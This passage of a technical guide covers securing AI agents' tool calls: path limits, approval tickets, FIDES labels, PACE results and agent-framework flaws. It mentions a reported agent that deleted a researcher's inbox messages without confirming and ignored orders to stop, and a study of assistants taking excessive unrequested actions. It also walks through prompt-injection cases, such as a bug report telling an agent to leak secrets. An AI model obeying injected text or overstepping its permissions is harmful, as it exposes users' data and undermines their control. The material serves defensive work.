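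An injected instruction could also make the agent save a note containing more instructions, which the agent could then read as part of its task in a later conversation. Keeping the folder it reads from separate from the folder it writes to prevents this unless someone copies the note across.

The filesystem MCP server, as Beber describes it, takes a single list of allowed directories for both reading and writing. A developer who needs different limits for each can use the operating system's file permissions, for example by making the folder of sales figures read-only for the account that runs the server.

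Creating a file also needs less permission than replacing one. If the agent only adds new reports, the tool can refuse to save over an existing file. An attacker then can't use the tool to destroy old reports, or to overwrite the nightly script through a hard link, since the link's name already exists.

### Taking the path away from the model

The shop can avoid most of these problems by not asking the model for a path. The nightly job needs `save_report` as it is, but the agent only needs somewhere to put a report, so the shop can register a smaller function:

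```python
@function_tool
def save_sales_report(text: str) -> str:
    """Save a sales report."""
    name = f"{date.today()}-{uuid4().hex}.txt"
    with open(REPORTS / name, "x") as file:
        file.write(text)
    return f"Saved as {name}."
```

The program chooses the folder, a random name and the `.txt` ending. The `"x"` mode makes Python create a new file and fail if the name is already taken, even by a link. The model still controls the text, so the shop should limit the text's length to keep an attacker from filling the disk.

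If employees prefer titles such as "June sales" to random file names, the program can store the title separately and show it in the list of reports. If the title has to be part of the file name, CodeQL's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* recommends a library function such as Werkzeug's `secure_filename`, which reduces a user's text to a plain file name. The program should still add the file extension itself, because many systems use it to decide how to open a file.

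For reading, the program can give the model a label instead of a path. Suppose an employee wants a summary of a supplier's price list and selects the file in the chat page. The program opens the file and tells the model that `file-1` is available. As with the order labels, the reading tool accepts only labels from this conversation and looks up the open file in a private record. Since the program has already opened the file, replacing it with a link afterwards doesn't change what the tool reads.

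This works well when a person or the program knows in advance which files the task needs, but a coding agent often has to search a project to find the right file. The developer can instead let the agent name files relative to one open directory, and use `os.Root` or `RESOLVE_BENEATH` to block paths that lead outside it. This isn't enough by itself, because the project may contain files that can make other programs run commands automatically, such as Git's configuration. Keeping those files outside the directory or making them read-only is safer than forbidding them by name, since on Windows a different spelling of a name might get around the list.

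### Letting the operating system enforce the limit

All these designs depend on the tool's code being correct, but the operating system can limit the damage if it isn't. The shop could run its file tools in a separate process, under an account that can read the sales figures, add files to the reports folder and do little else. The tool then couldn't have changed the nightly script, even with the original check, which accepted all four paths.

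The limit also needs to cover programs that a tool starts. In the `git_diff` flaw, Git itself wrote the file, so the destination never went through the server's path checks. Running Git under an account without permission to change that file would have stopped the write.

Some platforms impose such a limit by default. *File System*, a page in the documentation for the app framework Tauri, notes that apps on Android and iOS can normally access only their own folder. On a desktop or server, a program usually has all the permissions of the account that started it. If that account is an administrator's, a single bad path can give an attacker control of the machine.

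Running the file tools in a separate process matters because the main program often needs files that the tools don't. The main program has to read its own settings and the password for the shop's database, and file tools running in the same process could read those too.

If everyone's requests run under the same account, the same file permissions apply to every employee. When warehouse staff and accountants share an agent, the file-reading tool still has to get the employee's identity from the session and check whether that person may open the requested report.

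## Checks between the model's request and the function's execution

Once the model has requested a call, the program has information that nobody had when the developer registered the tool. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email skill that always calls `send_email(body)`. The skill's written instructions may have the model fill in a fixed template, which is harmless, or copy a password into the body, which is malicious. Both versions have the same code and schema, so a reviewer who looks only at those can't tell them apart. Just before the email is sent, the program has the actual text, the user's request and a record of what the model has read, and it can still stop the call.

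### What the dispatcher has to check

The dispatcher should look up the requested name only among the tools registered to the agent that made the request. The shop's customer agent and staff agent may run in the same program. If the dispatcher searches every function in that program, a customer's chat could lead to a call to a staff tool.

The request also has to come from a response the model just produced. A framework keeps the conversation as a list of records, including function calls. If part of that list comes back from the customer's browser, the program can't assume the model produced every call in it. Saved conversations carry a similar risk, and Microsoft advises developers to treat a session restored from an untrusted source as untrusted input. The shop can keep the history on its own server and run only the calls in the latest response from the model's provider.

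If a call needs approval, the approval has to match that exact call. When an employee approves a £20 refund for order 48213, this shouldn't cover £2,000, a different order or a second £20. The program can ensure this by storing the call when it asks for approval, then running the stored copy:

When the model requests a function, a handler looks up the name among the tools assigned to that agent. If the name isn't there, the handler returns "No such tool." If the tool doesn't need approval, the handler runs it immediately with the requested arguments and the current session. Otherwise, it stores the tool, arguments and session under a random ticket ID, asks an employee to approve the call, and returns "Waiting for an employee."

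def approve(ticket, employee):
    if not employee.may_approve:
        return "Not allowed."
    tool, arguments, session = pending.pop(ticket)
    return tool.run(arguments, session)
```

The employee's answer contains only the ticket, so nobody can change the amount along the way. `pop` removes the stored call, so each approval works once. `refund_order` still has to check the order when it runs, because the customer may have received a refund some other way in the meantime.

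An argument can also refer to something that changes. If an employee approves sending `june.txt`, someone could replace the file's contents before the program sends it. Li and colleagues' system, PACE, therefore stores the value or a reference to a specific version of it.

OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), published in July, lists 2.5.0 as the version in which Google's Agent Development Kit gained missing checks of this kind.

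### Filtering arguments

After the dispatcher finds the tool, it can pass the call through a filter, which can refuse the call or change its arguments. Rules about one function usually belong inside that function, but filters are useful for rules that cover several calls. For example, `refund_order` compares each refund with its order but doesn't count refunds across orders. A filter that does could pause refunds once the agent has made 40 in an hour. Microsoft leaves limits like this to developers who use its Agent Framework, because the reasonable number of requests depends on the application.

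The order of filters matters if one of them changes arguments. If one filter checks the recipient of an email and a later one replaces the nickname "accounts" with a full address, the email goes to an address that nothing has checked. The final check has to run on the values the function will receive. PACE's strict version checks a call again after changing it, but the version Li and colleagues tested could make some repairs without a second check.

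Some filters look for signs of an attack. *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a blog article about OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, recommends scanning arguments for suspicious content such as SQL fragments. This may catch crude attacks, but it is a blocklist, so it misses attacks the list doesn't cover. It would also flag harmless arguments from a support agent whose customers ask about databases.

### Asking a person

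For some calls, the program has to pause and ask a person, because no filter can check whether a customer's kettle really arrived broken. The pause has to be in the program's code, because a model may ignore an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

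A refund meets Microsoft's criteria for requiring approval because its side effect is hard to reverse. A search for one order changes nothing, but a tool that exported every order should probably require approval because it would return a lot of sensitive data at once.

For `resend_receipt`, a limit on the number of receipts seems more sensible than approval. Strictly read, the criteria require approval because the function sends an email, which nobody can take back. But the receipt can only go to the customer who placed the order, and an employee who had to approve every receipt would soon stop reading the requests.

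### How people use approvals

In August 2026, Yan tested three ways of handling permissions with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. The test involved no attacker. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, which included dealing with email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

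One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight run, and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far.

The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five of the actions didn't fit any category and ran automatically.

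| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups. The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, yet felt about as much in control as the others. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, they still blocked significantly fewer excessive actions than the group that had to approve each action, but the difference from the group with the reviewing model was no longer statistically significant.

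Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules rarely determined in advance whether an action would run. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why this group said yes so often. People who chose "never" for a category got no requests about it, so the requests may have gone mostly to more permissive people. But that doesn't explain the low overall figure, since the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

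Every action that read private information went too far, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything the participants needed. They couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed.

Even the group asked to approve or reject each action let about 40% of the excessive ones through. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group approved. Excluding that call, the group still let about a third through.

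The simulation involved no real money or data, and people might be more careful with their own. They might also become less careful after months of requests, which a session of about 11 minutes can't show. Yan recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. In the original random sample, that group's disadvantage was slightly larger.

A rule such as "never delete" also depends on knowing which tools delete things. Yan had a model classify tools by their names, descriptions and schemas. In a simulation of "never" rules, these classifications let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. The shop has few enough tools to classify by hand.

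The shop's employees should do better than Yan's participants, because they can look up the order and have a refund policy to follow. The shop can also put the clear parts of that policy into code. If the shop never gives refunds more than 60 days after delivery, `refund_order` can reject later requests, so employees see only the ones that need judgement.

### Labelling what the model has read

An employee who reviews a refund can see the order and the amount, but not which text led the model to request the refund. The program can't determine this either, because an argument from a model carries no record of its origin. Information-flow control addresses this by treating the model's next call as possibly influenced by everything the model has read.

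In May 2026, Microsoft released a system of this kind, FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), each piece of content carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is "trusted" if the developer controls the source and "untrusted" if an outsider could have written the content. The confidentiality label is "public", "private" or, for the most sensitive data, "user identity".

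FIDES combines the labels of everything the model has read in the current run, and the most restrictive label wins:

```text
integrity:        untrusted if anything read so far is untrusted,
                  otherwise trusted

confidentiality:  the highest level read so far, where
                  public < private < user_identity
```

The developer then sets limits on tools that could do harm. A tool with `accepts_untrusted=False` can't run once the model has read anything untrusted. A tool with `max_allowed_confidentiality` set can't run once the model has read anything above that confidentiality level. FIDES compares the combined labels with these limits before the tool runs.

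Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts through bug reports on GitHub. It can read reports, read and write project files, and post public comments. An attacker submits what looks like an ordinary report about a failed build, but adds an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. Suppose the model obeys:

| Requested call | Labels before the call | What FIDES does |
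|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Trusted, public | Allows it |
| Read the file of secrets | Untrusted, public | Allows it |
| Post a comment | Untrusted, private | Refuses, because this tool accepts only public content |

If the attacker had asked the agent to change a project file instead, FIDES would have blocked that too, because the file-writing tool doesn't accept untrusted content. FIDES blocks both requests even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

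The comment tool in this example has a limit on confidentiality but none on integrity, so a hostile report could apparently still make the agent post a misleading comment, as long as the agent hadn't read anything private. According to Microsoft's post, FIDES blocks comments while any untrusted text is in scope, but that doesn't match the settings shown in the post. A developer who needs that protection should set it explicitly and test it.

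Developers also have to label their data sources. According to Microsoft's post, output from an unlabelled tool is trusted and public by default, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. Setting the default explicitly is safest, but even the stricter of these two treats the output as public. If a developer forgot to label the file-reading tool, the secrets in the example would count as public, and FIDES would let the agent post them.

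The most-restrictive rule can also block legitimate work. Once the agent has read one bug report, FIDES normally treats the rest of the run as untrusted. If an honest user reports a typo, the agent can't correct it, even though Microsoft gave it the file-writing tool partly to make such corrections. A developer can have FIDES ask a person instead of refusing, but the result then depends on how carefully that person reads the request.

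The shop would have the same problem if `search_orders` returned delivery notes. After one search, FIDES would block any refund tool that doesn't accept untrusted content. The narrower search, which leaves out the notes, avoids this.

The labels also don't record who the data belongs to. Two customers' orders can both be labeled private, so FIDES couldn't detect the agent putting one customer's order in an email to the other. The narrower `resend_receipt` prevents that mistake.

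By default, FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the main model, which receives only a reference to it. If the agent needs a summary, a second model with no tools reads the text and writes one, so instructions in the text can't make that model call a tool. FIDES labels the summary as untrusted too. The drawbacks are the extra model call and the detail that summaries leave out.

According to the documentation, FIDES is available only for Python so far. Its dry-run mode tracks labels without blocking anything, so a developer can see how much ordinary work a set of limits would interrupt.

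### Comparing a call with the user's request

FIDES doesn't check whether the user asked for an action. If an employee asks for last month's sales figures and the model calls a function to email them to a supplier, the labels may allow the call. Progent and PACE can restrict such calls more precisely.

Progent, published in 2025, enforces rules about tools and their arguments. At the shop, such a rule could allow the staff agent to send email only to the shop's own addresses. The rule would apply whether the model got an address from an employee or from a stranger's note.

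PACE also accounts for where the data came from. It first turns the user's request into permissions, which specify what the agent may do, to which resources, with which arguments, and within what budget and time. This step uses only the authenticated request, so nothing the model reads or writes later can add a permission.

PACE makes two checks before a call runs. One works out the call's effects from descriptions the developer supplied and checks whether the user's permissions cover them. The other traces how data has moved through the run and looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful action.

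Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. They ran other defences on the same benchmarks. The table shows two of these benchmarks, MCPTox, which puts attacks in tool descriptions, and PASB, which covers a range of attacks on agents. Each range runs from the lowest result among the three models to the highest, and the attack figures are for the most successful type of attack:

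| | No defence | Progent | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox: attacks that succeeded | 32.5–86.9% | 8.8–46.4% | 0.0–2.7% |
| MCPTox: refusals | 0.2–28.0% | 45.9–78.4% | 0.6–28.6% |
| PASB: attacks that succeeded | 85.0–97.5% | 62.5–80.0% | 0.0–5.0% |
| PASB: tasks completed | 98.5–100% | 98.5–100% | 97.7–100% |

Progent's rules seem to have been too strict for MCPTox and too loose for PASB, and better rules might have improved its results. Li and colleagues prepared PACE's policies for each benchmark and ran the competing systems themselves.

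Their results for FIDES need more caution. Attacks on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, succeeded in 24% to 40% of cases with FIDES, compared with 5% to 19% without any defence, and the agent completed far fewer tasks with FIDES. A system that blocks calls shouldn't make attacks more successful, so the set-up probably explains much of this.

PACE did less well on one version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for attacks that adapted to the defence. The search failed in all 30 cases with PACE and succeeded in 21 without it. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

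A separate experiment with Qwen-3.8-27B shows how much each check contributes. These are the results on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Data paths only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Permissions and effects only | 0.0% | 64.6% |

Blocking harmful calls that untrusted data may have influenced stopped every attack, but it also stopped most of the useful work, because an agent that reads email or web pages is nearly always acting on text someone else wrote. Comparing each call's effects with the user's request stopped the same attacks and left most tasks working.

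The version of PACE used in the main tests avoids much of this loss by combining the two checks. It can let a call run even if the path check blocks it, as long as the user's permissions cover the call. Li and colleagues prove that PACE cuts every recorded path from protected data to a harmful call, but only for the strict version and only if the developer has described the tools correctly.

Even the more lenient version can lower task completion. The drop was at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but in the smaller experiment, completion on another benchmark, AgentDyn, fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

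Permissions drawn from a request also work best when the request is specific. If an employee asks the shop's agent to work through a spreadsheet of refunds without naming any orders, the agent can't do the job unless its permissions cover everything the spreadsheet lists, including a line that a stranger added. The shop would still need an employee to approve each refund.

### Flaws in the framework itself

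These checks assume that the framework runs only the functions it is supposed to. On 5 August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented research that undermines this assumption. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) lists the six affected frameworks as LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. In Claroty's podcast *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal gives a count of 21 findings and 12 CVE entries, rather than 11 flaws, for research that also included software from Cloudflare.

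According to Tal, an attacker could exploit the LangChain flaw whether or not the agent had any tools. The problem was in how the framework saved an agent's memory and loaded it again. During loading, the framework could create Python objects of the attacker's choosing, which let the attacker run code on the host. Tal says the request that started the attack looked fairly innocent, so a classifier trained to detect prompt injections wouldn't necessarily have stopped it.

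CrewAI's developers wanted only the text of PDF files, but the library they used also processed images, fonts and compressed data. An attacker could exploit a weakness in that processing by getting the agent to open a PDF.

Check Point explains that some of the flaws let an attacker take over a LangGraph server, but only if the application let users control a filter for searching saved states and stored those states in SQLite or Redis. LangChain's hosted service uses a different database, so this attack doesn't work there. The fixes are in LangGraph 1.0.10, version 3.0.1 of its SQLite package, and version 1.0.2 of its Redis package.

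A developer therefore can't tell everything an attacker could do from the list of registered tools. The framework's own code also processes text from the model, for example when it reads a request or saves a conversation, and a flaw in that code may let an attacker do things that no registered tool allows. Suppose the shop had registered only `search_orders` in a framework with a flaw like LangChain's. An attacker who could run code in the shop's program could also have called `delete_customer`, because the program contained both the function and the database login.

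A short tool list still helps. Most of the flaws were simple to fix, according to Tal, and updating the framework removes them from an application. But an update doesn't make a registered `delete_customer` function safe, because an attacker can misuse it without finding a flaw in the framework. Developers therefore have to limit the tools as well as keep the framework up to date. Check Point also advises requiring a login on any self-hosted LangGraph server, because LangGraph doesn't include one.

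### Keeping an attacker inside one process

An attacker who can run code in the shop's program can bypass the dispatcher, the filters and FIDES, because they all run in the same process as that code. The operating system can still limit what that process does.

*Black Hat 2026* describes how Codex CLI runs its tools inside an operating-system sandbox. In the default mode, tools can write only to the project's folder and can't use the network. On Linux, the sandbox also blocks dangerous system calls (requests from a program to the operating system). These limits take effect before the first tool runs and apply even if the model writes malicious code.

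The sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers, which usually run as separate processes on the same machine or elsewhere. The article recommends a container for each server, with read-only access to the project and no network connection. A server that looks up the weather needs a connection, but a developer can restrict that connection to the weather service.

At the shop, the payment password is the most important thing to keep out of the agent's process. A small separate service could hold the password and do nothing except refund orders. It would check the order, the amount and the employee's approval itself, so an attacker who had taken over the agent's process couldn't skip those checks.

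This service shouldn't rely on a customer ID from the agent's process, because an attacker who controlled that process could send any ID. The login system could instead give each customer a signed token that expires after a few minutes, and the service could check the signature. The attacker could then act only for customers whose tokens passed through the agent during the attack. Check Point similarly recommends avoiding long-lived passwords and keys where possible, and giving each credential only the access the agent needs.

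The isolation itself can have flaws. Tal reports that the Check Point team broke through the separation between customers on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' code on shared machines, and could read almost any customer's secrets. Cloudflare fixed the flaws but didn't publish an advisory, so companies that run the same software on their own servers may not know they need the version from June 2026 or later.

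Even without such a flaw, an attacker inside the agent's process could read the agent's conversations and change its answers. The shop should therefore run its customer agent and staff agent in separate processes with separate database logins, so that an attack through a customer's chat doesn't also expose the sales figures.
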